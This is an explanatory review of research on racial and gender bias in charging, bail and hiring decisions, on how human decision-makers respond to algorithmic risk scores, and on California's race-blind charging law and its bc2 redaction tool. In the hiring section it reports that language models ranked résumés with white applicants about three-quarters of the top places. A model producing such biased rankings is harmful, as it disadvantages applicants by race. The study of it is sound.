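If prosecutors charged 18.5% of Black suspects and 13.5% of white suspects with a felony for the same conduct, most people would call that serious discrimination, but a study of this size would have only about a 25% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 840 prosecutors for each race. The experiment is good evidence against very large bias in a case like this one, but it can't distinguish moderate bias from none. It provides even less evidence about blinding, because only one of the five versions left race out, while two described a Black man and two a white man.

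The fine amounts are even harder to compare. The average was $247, but some prosecutors wanted $5,000, and one more answer of that size would raise the average for a group of 187 by about $27. Robertson, Wright and Baughman (2022), in *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion*, stress how widely the answers varied. According to Inquest, 3% of prosecutors would have brought no charge, while some recommended up to two years of confinement. Judging by these answers, Johnson's outcome depended more on which prosecutor got his file than on any race effect the study could have missed.

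The researchers emailed 4,484 prosecutors, and 12% completed the survey. Those who gave 15 minutes to an academic study may be more careful than their colleagues. Robertson suggests a different explanation for the result in the University of Utah College of Law's *Baughman Co-Authors Study on Prosecutors' Race and Class Biases* (2020). He says prosecutors had been under public scrutiny for some time when the study took place in 2017 and 2018, and had trained themselves to avoid bias. He still favours blinding prosecutors to race.

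### Mock jurors and racially charged trials

Researchers have tested mock jurors far more often than judges to see whether people correct for race when they notice it. Samuel Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth began this work with two articles, in 2000 and 2001, and reviewed it in *'Race Salience' in Juror Decision-making* (2009). In their first experiment, Black and white participants read five short summaries of trials over racially charged incidents, such as a church arson with a racist motive. Black participants were less likely to convict a Black defendant than a white one, while white participants treated the two alike.

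That result was hard to reconcile with studies of real trials, some of which had found that white jurors were influenced by race. Sommers and Ellsworth wrote a second version of one of the summaries, a domestic assault case, that left out the defendant's racial language. Participants still learned the race of the defendant and the victim, and the rest of the evidence was the same. White participants again treated Black and white defendants alike in the racially charged version, but in the neutral version they were more likely to convict the Black defendant. The 2001 article reported the same pattern for a fight between basketball players, which Rachlinski and colleagues used as the basis for their battery case.

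Their explanation is that many white Americans have negative associations with Black people but sincerely want to avoid prejudice, or at least the appearance of it. A trial full of racial insults reminds them to be careful. In an ordinary assault case nothing reminds them, so the associations influence the verdict.

Other researchers have repeated the finding. In a four-year project in England and Wales, Thomas and Balmer (2007) found that the defendant's race affected white mock jurors when an assault had no racial motive, but not when it did. In *Reducing White Juror Bias* (2009), Cohn and colleagues showed white American students a video of a Black man on trial for attempted vehicular homicide. The students were less likely to convict him when he said that the crowd he was fleeing had shouted racial abuse. Their scores on a measure of racist beliefs predicted their verdicts only in the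 version without the abuse. But the defendant was always Black, so the students may have felt sympathy for a victim of racism without becoming more even-handed.

Attempts to make race an issue in other ways have had mixed results. Sommers (2006) asked some mock jurors questions about race before the trial, as a lawyer might during jury selection. Both Black and white participants who were asked these questions thought a Black defendant less likely to be guilty, but the difference did not persist after deliberation. Sommers and Ellsworth also describe an experiment they abandoned and never published, in which the defence lawyer accused the police of sweeping racism. The accusation, which had little support in the evidence, did not reduce white participants' bias.

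Studies that ignore these differences are likely to disagree with one another. *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making* (Mitchell, Haw and colleagues, 2005) notes that two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reached conflicting conclusions about whether mock jurors are biased against Black defendants. Sommers and Ellsworth's work suggests one reason. Suppose that white jurors convict Black defendants 20 points more often than white defendants in neutral cases and equally often in racially charged ones, and that Black jurors convict Black defendants 20 points less often in both. A meta-analysis of studies with mostly white participants and neutral cases will then show a clear bias against Black defendants, while one with more Black participants or more charged cases may show none. *The Effect of Defendant Race and Race Salience on Jury Verdicts* (Allen, 2025),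 an undergraduate thesis, still describes conflicting findings on both the defendant's race and its salience.

Sommers and Ellsworth now regret the term "race salience" because readers take it to mean how visible the defendant's race is. In their studies, all participants knew his race, and they varied whether the trial was about race. They say that giving some participants a race label, or adding a photo, would test a different idea.

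This makes the judges' result more puzzling. The judges appear to have read the neutral version of the battery case, since Rachlinski and colleagues mention no racial language in it. White judges were even-handed when the case simply stated race, but white mock jurors were not. Perhaps professional training makes judges alert to smaller cues. Or the judges may have been alert because they were sitting among colleagues in a session where researchers had just asked them to "participate actively in your own education".

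### Other explanations for the results

People who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual, and experiments on paper can't easily distinguish this from a wish to be fair. The mock-juror studies come closest to doing so. Participants in both versions knew they were in a study, so being watched can't by itself explain why they were biased in only one. But a story full of racial insults makes the study's purpose easier to guess.

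If judges correct themselves whenever they think about race, reminding real judges of it should reduce disparities, but a private reminder should do little if they correct themselves only when they have an audience.

The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges' awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026) reports on a talk about a five-year experiment that Will Dobbie, an economist at Harvard, and his team ran in two court systems. The team surveyed judges about racial gaps in pretrial release and found that many were wrong about their own records. It then gave the judges training, plus accurate figures for their court and for their own decisions. The judges' beliefs became more accurate, but the gap between white and nonwhite defendants' release rates did not change.

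This is the most important recent evidence on the subject because the decisions were real. It counts against the idea that awareness of bias is enough, but doesn't entirely refute it. A judge may not think of a statistic from a training session during a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes, whereas she can see a word on the page in front of her. She may also believe that the gap reflects differences between the cases. The result doesn't contradict Gillis and colleagues' model either, because in that model an officer learns how often each group actually fails, while the feedback that the newspaper describes was about whom the judges released.

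An earlier plan by Dobbie and colleagues would have tested the effect of an audience more directly. It involved about 50 Texas bail judges and public report cards showing the racial gaps in each judge's decisions, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*.

Written cases may also understate bias. Sommers and Ellsworth point out that a defendant sitting in the courtroom may call up stereotypes that a summary does not. *Racial Bias and Ingroup Bias in Judicial Decisions* supports them with a more realistic experiment, in which lawyers judged cases in virtual-reality courtrooms. Their decisions were racially biased, and adding a small sample of judges and prosecutors barely changed the results. The participants' worries about immigration or terrorism explained little of the bias. So legal training does not reliably protect against bias when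 race is visible but nobody mentions it.

The mock-juror finding about racially charged trials has the best support because several teams have repeated it, but it concerns the subject of the trial. The claim that judges correct themselves when a file states the defendant's race rests mainly on one study with weak statistical evidence. The experiment with prosecutors was too small to show whether they do the same.

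### Stating race on a form or leaving clues to it

A case file can state a defendant's race, or it can contain a name or photo that suggests it. If people correct only for what they notice, stating race is safer. The worst file would omit race but keep the name, which can suggest race without reminding the reader to correct for it. Illinois's pretrial report does this, although the judge also sees the defendant. A prosecutor who decides on charges from paper may have only the name or other clues.

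There is some evidence that names affect sentencing. *Jamal vs James*, in Public Health Post, describes a study which found that Florida judges gave longer sentences to men with stereotypically Black names. The pattern held when Americans online sentenced a series of Black defendants who differed only in how stereotypically Black their names were. Since these defendants were all Black, the bias was not just between Black and white, and stating each defendant's race on a form would not remove it. Photos raise the same problem. Sommers and Ellsworth cite a study of murder trials with white victims in which Black defendants were more likely to receive a death sentence if their faces looked more stereotypically Black.

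The evidence that a line stating the defendant's race would help is weaker. White mock jurors in the neutral cases knew the defendant's race and were biased anyway. A label alone also made almost no difference to Mallari and colleagues' online workers, whose predictions shifted only when they saw a photo as well. An office that removes race from its files should therefore remove names and photos too, and one that can't has no good reason to expect that stating race will make up for it. Blinding has a drawback if some prosecutors use their knowledge of race to offset earlier bias, as *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) argues they do.

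Nobody has yet compared these forms in an adequate experiment with prosecutors. To detect a 5-point racial gap in felony charges on each of two forms, one with a race line and one with only a name, researchers would need about 3,400 prosecutors. At the response rate of Robertson and colleagues' survey, that would take 28,000 invitations. Researchers could recruit fewer prosecutors by asking each to judge many files, but prosecutors who saw race vary from file to file would soon guess what the study was about and might then try harder than usual to be fair.

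## Experiments in which people receive an algorithm's advice

An office that hides race from its staff may still give them a risk score, which can change how they treat different groups even if nobody intended it to. Researchers test this by showing a tool's prediction to only some participants, or by showing participants different predictions about the same person. In most of these experiments, as at the Illinois bail hearing, participants knew the race or sex of the person they were judging, but the tool did not use it.

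### Averages with and without gender

In the model of an officer with false beliefs, a gender-blind tool can leave her with a wider gap between men and women than a gender-aware one. Gillis and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,241 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The participants made 14,248 guesses about how well strangers had done in a six-question maths test, which 207 men and 189 women had taken in an earlier study. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, and earned more for closer guesses.

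They also saw an "assistant", which was the average score of other test-takers. It came in six versions. The average covered everyone, people in the same age group, or people of the same age group and education, and it either mixed women and men or included only people of the test-taker's gender. All participants learned the overall average at the start, so the version that averaged everyone gave them no new information.

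Women did better than men on the test. The table shows how the average guess for women compared with the average guess for men.

| Who was in the average | Women and men mixed | Test-taker's own gender only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Men rated higher | No detectable gap |
| Same age group | Men rated higher, by less | No detectable gap |
| Same age group and education | Men rated higher, by least | No detectable gap |

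When participants saw the mixed averages, which had no gap between women and men, their guesses still had one. When they saw the single-gender averages, which put women ahead, their guesses had no gap. This is much as the model predicts, since a person's final gap in the model lies between the one she believed in and the one in the data. The equal guesses were inaccurate because the data favoured women. Participants' prior belief favoured men, and they moved only about halfway from it towards the data. If they had trusted the assistant more, they would have rated women higher.

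Gillis and colleagues caution that open bias against women did not cause the result. In their data, women were less likely than men to have a degree, and female graduates, particularly older ones, did better than male graduates. Suppose that 30% of women and 50% of men have degrees, and that participants guess 70% for any graduate and 50% for anyone else. Their average guess is then 56% for women and 60% for men, even though they treat a woman and a man with the same education identically. If female graduates average 80%, male graduates 65% and everyone else 50%, the true averages are 59% for women and 57.5% for men. The participants' error is to assume that a degree predicts the same performance for both sexes.

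The researchers could check this because they had chosen 12 women and 12 men with matching ages and education. Participants with the mixed, gender-blind assistant rated these matched women and men about equally. Those with a single-gender assistant raised their guesses for women more, which widened the gap between matched women and men but also brought it closer to the true gap. The experiment therefore supports opposite conclusions about the gender-blind assistant, which produced the larger gap between all women and all men but the smaller gap between matched women and men.

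The results do not settle whether people respond to a blind score as Bayesians or as naive averagers. The two kinds of reasoning lead to different gaps only if people start with different expectations of matched men and women, and on average these participants did not.

The findings are also preliminary. When they registered the experiment in 2022, the researchers planned 375 participants for each of the two versions based on age group and 125 for each of the other four. They calculated that the two age-based versions alone would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, about a third of a question. A gap of a few points could therefore exist even where they found "no detectable gap". Gillis and colleagues are firmer in a June 2025 summary, where they conclude the experiment confirms that leaving protected characteristics out of decision aids can have unintended consequences for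 fairness.

### A race-blind score and readers who see race

A tool that leaves out race can still widen a racial gap if people follow it more readily for one group than for another. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with 554 Mechanical Turk workers. They built a pretrial tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants, using age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and missed court dates. Each worker read short profiles of 25 defendants, including race and gender, and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested if released. Some workers also saw the tool's prediction.

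To measure the tool's influence, the researchers compared the two groups' estimates for the same defendant. If workers without the tool average 40%, the tool predicts 60% and workers with the tool average 52%, the tool has moved the average 12 of the 20 points towards its prediction, so its influence is 0.6. When the tool's prediction was lower than the average estimate of workers without it, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the prediction was higher, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. This difference produced the study's best-known finding, that workers were 25.9% more strongly influenced to raise their estimates for Black defendants than for white ones.

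The difference in points of risk is small. Where the tool's prediction was higher, it raised workers' average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. Chance could explain the 1.2-point difference (p = 0.076). Counting every prediction separately gives a much lower p-value, but ignores that each worker made 25 predictions.

The tool also made workers more accurate, by about the same proportion for both races. Overall, their false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants to whom they gave at least a 50% risk, fell from 17.7% to 14.8%. The tool alone would have had a rate of 10.1%. With the tool, workers' rate was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white ones.

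Workers who saw the score went above it 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white ones. Once the researchers controlled for each defendant's record, race was not significantly related to these departures. Workers were adding risk for past arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which Black defendants had more of on average and which the tool had already counted. Suppose the tool puts a man with five convictions at 50%, including 15 points for the convictions. A worker who raises this to 60% because of the convictions has counted them twice.

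Hiding race from the workers would not have stopped this double counting, because the profile would still have included the criminal record. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people depart from an algorithm more sensibly when they know its inputs, so explaining which facts the score already includes might do more. Hiding race could at most remove the workers' direct response to it, and the experiment can't show how much difference that would make, because every worker saw race.

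### A score that makes people weigh risk more heavily

Bail judges weigh risk against a defendant's liberty. A risk score might improve a judge's estimate of the risk and also make her give it more weight. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 2,140 online workers. About half dealt with bail cases and half with applications for government home-improvement loans. In each half, a quarter of the workers estimated risk and three-quarters made decisions. Green and Chen kept these tasks apart because asking people to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk that the workers making decisions perceived.

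In the bail cases, workers saw the defendant's race and gender, and the tool's score used neither. Workers who saw the score detained 42.1% of defendants, compared with 44.5% for those who didn't, but their decisions depended more on perceived risk. They were 6 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and 9 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%.

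This change can widen a racial gap without any dislike or false belief. The workers estimated a somewhat higher risk on average for Black defendants than for white defendants. For one defendant with an estimated risk of 40% and another at 35%, the researchers' fitted curves imply that a typical worker without the score would detain the first 42% of the time and the second 35%, a gap of 7 points. With the score, the figures are 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points. The score makes detention less likely for both defendants, but the drop is larger for the one with the lower estimated risk.

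The racial gap in actual detention decisions rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points by the researchers' main calculation. Their separate averages for Black and white defendants imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. They simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates, and concluded that the extra weight on risk added 1.9 points to the gap. That figure assumes that one group's estimates represent what another group was thinking.

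In the loan cases, neither the workers nor the tool had information about race or gender. The score lowered workers' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they rejected about the same share of applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). In simulations where the score changed only their estimates, the rejection rate was about 15%. Workers did not seem to notice that the score had also changed how they made decisions. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

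Hiding defendants' race can't prevent this effect. A worker who gave more weight to risk would widen the gap even without knowing the defendants' race, because the records that the score summarises differ by race.

Something similar may happen with judges. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The experiment compared only decisions, so it can't show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

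Green and Chen's two studies use data from 2018 and 2020, and their participants' decisions did not affect real defendants. Newer experiments have tested advice in real cases and advice that is biased.

### A randomised trial with a real judge

In the Dane County trial by Imai and colleagues, the judge saw the PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and nobody else knew which would come next, so prosecutors could not steer cases towards or away from the printout. It contained the three PSA scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation on bail. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. A judge presiding over a hearing would ordinarily also know the defendant's race and sex.

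The first year's data contain 943 cases without the score and 948 with it, and the judge released exactly 705 defendants in each group on a signature bond. The score also changed little by race among men, whom the researchers analysed separately because there were too few women. The published counts give these shares of men who had to post cash bail:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
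| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (28.7%) | 110 of 368 (29.9%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24.1%) | 100 of 376 (26.6%) |
| Gap | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |

With so few men, the true change in the gap could be from about 10 points narrower to 8 points wider. The trial is evidence against a large change in the racial gap, but it was too small to detect the change of 1 or 2 points that Green and Chen found with online workers.

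The gap between women and men seems to have widened, judging by the earlier figures for signature bonds. Almost all of the extra leniency towards women went to non-white women. Without the score, 17 of 81 non-white women had to post cash bail, and with it 6 of 73 did. Among white women, 21% had to post cash bail with or without the score. The drop for non-white women amounts to about nine defendants, so it may well be due to chance, and the researchers did not estimate effects for these groups separately.

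Women and men differ in risk, so treating them differently isn't necessarily unfair. Imai and colleagues therefore compared women and men within three groups: defendants who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, those whom cash bail would keep out of trouble, and those who would get into trouble regardless. Even without the score, the judge was more likely to demand cash bail from men than from women in the same group. With the score, the difference appeared to grow, most clearly when trouble meant a new violent crime.

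Nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision, so the researchers had to estimate these categories from age, sex, race, charges and criminal record. The estimates could be wrong if the judge knew something relevant that wasn't in the data, such as whether the defendant had a job. Violent crime also had the least data, with 109 cases among the 1,891 defendants and very few among women. The researchers tested how much hidden information would change their results and found that the estimates for women were the least certain.

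It is not clear why a sex-blind score would widen the gap. The score seemed to help the judge distinguish riskier men from safer ones, but the judge became more lenient with women whatever their risk. The judge may have treated women's scores as inflated, as validation studies suggest they often are. If so, the judge did roughly what Skeem and colleagues recommend, but without figures for how large the discount should be. There was weak evidence that women who had a score committed slightly more violent crime after release, which would mean that the judge discounted too much.

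The judge also did better relative to the tool than Green and Chen's workers did. Only 24% of the workers who saw the 2019 tool's predictions were more accurate than the tool. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations, which were harsher, unless a new crime counts as far worse than unnecessary bail. So a person who departs from a tool's advice may improve on it, and requiring judges to follow the score would have led to more cash bail.

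*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that also found little sign of harm. It measured how access to an algorithm affected gaps in children's health. In most cases, the estimates ruled out wider gaps by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status. The researchers also examined race, but did not include it in that conclusion. Health is a more meaningful outcome than a worker's prediction, but it can't show whether workers investigated some groups more than others.

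### Advice that favours one race

The tools in these experiments left out race. Recruiters may get advice from a system that favours one race, whether or not anyone intended it to. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Each task had five applicants, all with men's names. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. A separate group rated the other four as about equally qualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to choose more people of one race than of the other.

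Participants could tell an applicant's race from his name and from clubs on his résumé, such as an Asian student association. The researchers simulated the advice and decided how often it would favour each race. They based the moderately biased versions on how three language models ranked the résumés, with white applicants making up about three-quarters of those at the top. They also tested the reverse preference and two extreme versions, one that recommended only white applicants and one that recommended no white applicants.

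| Advice | Favoured white applicants, high-status jobs | Participants did so | Favoured white applicants, low-status jobs | Participants did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Mostly white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| No white applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

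Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly. They resisted extremely biased advice a little but still followed it most of the time, whichever race it favoured. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to prefer white applicants for high-status jobs when it recommended no white applicants.

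People might follow the advice less often in an office than they did in this experiment. The four good applicants were equally qualified, so choosing the recommended ones was a sensible way to break a tie. If one applicant had been clearly better, more people might have overruled the advice. In Green and Chen's first experiment, where defendants' records differed, workers moved only about 60% of the way towards the tool's advice. But employers with many similar applicants often face ties, and biased advice could then decide who gets a large share of the interviews.

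Participants also had little chance to notice the bias, because only one of the four tasks each person completed had extreme advice. A single list that recommends two white men might reflect bias or their qualifications. A preference for one race becomes visible only over many decisions, and only if someone has recorded the applicants' race. Individual recruiters are therefore badly placed to catch a biased system, even if their employer relies on them to do so. People may be poor safeguards even against ordinary mistakes. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in on an algorithm's least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

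Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an association test linking race and status, as they might in workplace bias training, before choosing applicants. Those who took the test first were about 13 points more likely to prefer Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, so any effect may have come from the test making people think about bias.

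The results are a little less reliable because the researchers discarded many tasks. They removed 345 of the 2,300 because participants chose the unqualified applicant, and another 429 because an error showed them the wrong mix of recommendations.

### Hiding the attribute and adding a score

The experiments so far varied the advice much more than they varied what people knew.

| Experiment | What the person saw | What the tool used |
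|---|---|---|
| Gillis and colleagues, maths test | Gender | Gender in half of the versions |
| Green and Chen, 2019 | Race and gender | Neither |
| Green and Chen, 2021, bail | Race and gender | Neither |
| Green and Chen, 2021, loans | Neither | Neither |
| Imai and colleagues, Dane County | Race and sex, at the hearing | Neither |
| Wilson and colleagues, hiring | Race, through names and clubs | Race, by design |

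None of these experiments compared people who knew the attribute with people who did not, so they can't show whether combining blinding with a score works better than using either alone. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that hiding names would not protect applicants from a biased tool, because recruiters who copy the advice almost exactly when they can see whom it favours will probably also copy it when they can't.

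A study by researchers at Monash University and the University of Gothenburg comes closer to the missing comparison. Sapia.ai, whose recruitment tool they tested, describes the study in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*. Evaluators who saw each applicant's gender chose significantly more men, while those who did not see it chose equal numbers of women and men. When evaluators saw both the gender and the tool's score, the preference for men disappeared. The company has an interest in this result, and its summary does not establish that a score works as well as blinding in other jobs or with other tools.

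Still, the result is plausible, because a score based on an applicant's own answers contains information about that person. The tool in the model gave everyone the same average when it left out sex, so it did nothing to correct a believed gap. Suppose an evaluator expects men to score 60 and women 50, and a man and a woman both get 58 from the tool. If she keeps those expectations but gives the tool's score 80% of the weight, she will put the man at 58.4 and the woman at 56.4, and the gap between her estimates shrinks from 10 points to 2.

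The Dane County judge also received individual scores that left out sex, yet the gap between women and men seemed to grow. The results may differ because an evaluator who trusts the score has no reason to treat a woman's 58 differently from a man's, whereas a judge may know that women reoffend less often than men with the same risk score.

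## California's race-blind charging law and its trial

Most experiments on algorithmic advice did not vary whether people knew the race of the person they were judging. Researchers have now done so with real criminal cases, in a randomised trial of race-blind charging. Charging is a prosecutor's decision, after the police refer a case, on whether to take someone to court and for which crimes. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to first decide whether to charge from a report without names, race or skin colour, before they read the full file.

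### From a proposal to a law

In 2015, Sah, Robertson and Baughman, in *Blinding prosecutors to defendants' race*, proposed hiding defendants' race from prosecutors wherever feasible. Robertson and Baughman later helped run the survey of 467 prosecutors that detected no racial bias. The proposal was motivated by how much prosecutors decide alone, since courts rarely review their choice of charges and about 95% of charged cases end in a plea bargain rather than a trial. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Sah and colleagues doubt that good faith is enough to prevent bias, and add that training often convinces people that only others are biased.

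Charging decisions are easier to blind than bail decisions because in many places prosecutors decide from a police file without meeting the defendant. There was also a federal precedent. Staff remove information about the defendant's race from the file before a committee of federal prosecutors considers whether a case is eligible for the death penalty, and only the paralegals who compile statistics know the defendant's race.

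Sah and colleagues also warned that a name, a photo or, in a segregated town, an address can reveal race, and that in a hate crime race is part of the case. A prosecutor might also feel less sympathy for a defendant without a name and treat him more harshly, so they suggested race-neutral pseudonyms as an alternative. They asked for pilot tests first.

San Francisco began a race-blind charging pilot with Stanford's Computational Policy Lab in 2019, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025). *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) appears to describe the same pilot, though it does not name the office. Prosecutors read a redacted report of a felony arrest and recorded whether they expected to charge the suspect. A day or two later, they read the full file and made the real decision, explaining any change.

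| Decision on the redacted report | Charged after the full file | Dismissed after the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of these 416 cases, or 35%. They chose to charge in 68% of cases after reading the redacted report and in 57% after reading the full file. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. Reading a report without personal details may make prosecutors harsher, or they may expect the full file to contain more evidence than it does. They may also choose "charge" at first when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later switch from dismissing to charging.

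The pilot could not show clearly whether blinding changed outcomes. The researchers picked cases at random, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review. Prosecutors charged 57% of suspects who had a blind review and 52% of the others, and the researchers found no significant difference after adjusting for the crime, the suspect's record and other facts. The raw gap was widest for Hispanic suspects, whom prosecutors charged 68% of the time after a blind review and 51% without one. There were only about 120 blind reviews of Hispanic suspects, so chance or differences between the cases could explain this gap. The office's earlier decisions had shown little sign of unequal treatment, so there may have been little bias for blinding to remove.

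The city used the system for only a few months before the pandemic and changes of leadership intervened. In 2021 Jeff Reisig, the district attorney of Yolo County, built a version into his office's case-management software. Poggio reports that a study of the county's data found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. This result may reassure the public, but it doesn't show that blinding had any effect, since prosecutors may already have been charging people evenly. State legislators used Yolo's procedure as their model and passed the law unanimously in 2022.

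### One case, reviewed twice

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) include a short robbery report as an example. In the report, a man says that a Black man in jean shorts and a red tank top robbed him. Police detain a man in matching clothes and describe him as Black, with a dark complexion and long black hair. The victim identifies him.

Before a prosecutor sees the report, a computer program or someone who has no part in charging the case must remove the stated race or ethnicity, name, and skin colour or complexion of every suspect, victim and witness. The victim becomes "Person 1" and the suspect "Person 2", so a reader can still follow who did what. The clothes and the long black hair stay in the report. Offices can choose to remove other clues to race.

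The prosecutor reads this version and records only whether the case should be charged. She may not look at photos, videos or anything else that could reveal race. Suppose she decides that the man should be charged.

The same prosecutor then reviews the whole file, including the names and any video, and chooses the actual charges. She can change her initial decision but must record why. For example, she might drop a robbery case because shop footage shows the suspect was somewhere else at the time. An office can give prosecutors a menu of standard reasons, such as a video that revealed a defence, as long as they can also write their own. Once the case is over, the public can request the recorded change and the reason for it.

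The county must also collect data on these reviews for researchers, including suspects' race. The Guidelines ask for the race of suspects "connected to those changes or failures", meaning cases where the prosecutor changed her decision or could not do a blind review. Read literally, that leaves out suspects whose second decision matched the first. Suppose prosecutors first decided to charge 100 white and 300 Black suspects, then dropped the cases against 30 of each group at the second review. They would have dropped 30% of the white suspects' cases but only 10% of the Black suspects' cases. Researchers who had data only on the changed decisions would see 30 dropped cases for each group and could not calculate these rates.

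Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026) lists crimes that offices can leave out of blind review, including homicides, hate crimes, gang crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and fights caught on video. Many of these depend on evidence that is hard to redact. Offices may exclude other crimes if they record their reasons. Blind review therefore applies mainly to more routine cases, where the California Department of Justice thinks unconscious bias is most likely because prosecutors make many quick decisions.

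The blind decision also covers only whether to charge a suspect. Almost all the prosecutors in Robertson and colleagues' survey would have charged Johnson, the man at the train station, with something, but they disagreed widely about how severely. Under the California procedure, they would have recorded "charge" without knowing his race, then learned it before choosing how severe the charge should be. A prosecutor whose bias affects only severity can follow the law exactly and still treat Black and white suspects differently. The law also leaves out plea bargaining, which Sah and colleagues wanted to blind.

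### How the redaction program works

Half of California's counties redact reports with bc2, a free program developed at the Computational Policy Lab. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the program and its developers' tests of it.

The program has to distinguish the name "Will" from the verb, and "black" describing a suspect from "black" describing a car. The version from the San Francisco pilot relied on fixed search patterns and lists of local street names, which the developers would have had to adapt for each of the state's roughly 600 police agencies. bc2 instead uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1.

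First, bc2 converts the police report, which may be a scan with handwritten pages, into text. GPT-4.1 then extracts the narrative passages and leaves out the form fields, which often state race. In a separate step, the model replaces each clue to race in those passages with a label such as "Victim 1" or "Street 2". The program keeps a list of the people it has labelled so each person has the same label throughout a long report. Finally, it compares the new text with the original. If the model has changed more than about a tenth of the characters, apart from the expected labels, the program rejects the result and tries again.

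bc2 removes more than the law demands. It also hides hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour, along with addresses, neighbourhoods, shops and landmarks. It translates foreign-language text into English and marks it as translated. The suspect in the state's example would therefore lose his long black hair as well as his complexion.

### What the program misses

To test bc2, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. They measured redaction on 1,067 that had narratives of at least 250 words and no sign of earlier redaction by officials. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, looked for clues that bc2 had missed, and the researchers used a small sample of human judgements to correct for GPT-5.5's errors. The table shows the share of narratives with at least one mention of each item.

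| | Original narrative | After bc2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Hair, eyes or skin colour | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 3.8% |
| Any item the state requires offices to remove | 98.2% | 3.3% |

Almost all of the original narratives included a name, but only about a quarter stated anyone's race or ethnicity. Removing only the words for race would therefore have left about three-quarters of the narratives unchanged.

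The 3.3% figure comes from a strict test, in which one missed word in a long narrative counts as a failure. Counting location too raises the failure rate to 6.7%. It was 30% before the researchers found the program's common mistakes, such as overlooking "W/F" for a white female, and rewrote its instructions. But they found some of those mistakes in the same reports they used to measure the improvement, and they acknowledge that the program may do worse on new ones. The human check was also small, covering 103 reports, of which only 25 had narratives of 250 words or more. At a failure rate of 3.3%, a reviewer would expect less than one failure among those 25.

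Offices that use bc2 reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports it processed in 2025. Counts for individual offices suggest that the program did no better than in the test, even though this rate is lower. Prosecutors abandoned 1,138 blind reviews because the program had missed something. The 0.7% rate counts the 93,091 cases that Los Angeles referred in the total, but Los Angeles gave no breakdown of its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is 1.6%. It was 3.8% in Contra Costa County, while San Luis Obispo County reported two misses in 10,737 cases. Both counties use the same program, so prosecutors in some offices probably let mistakes pass that others report.

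### Race as a bundle of signals

Even after a perfect redaction, a reader may infer a person's race from the remaining clues. Walia and colleagues draw on the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks". In this view, race is a collection of signals, such as name, neighbourhood, speech, clothes, religion and the company a person keeps, rather than a single fact that an editor can delete.

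Some of these signals have to stay in the file. A prosecutor can't decide whether to charge someone without knowing the alleged crime, and the racial makeup of the people arrested varies by crime. If a victim's words are in African American Vernacular English, rewriting them in standard English might change their meaning. The prosecutor also knows which county she works in and roughly who lives there.

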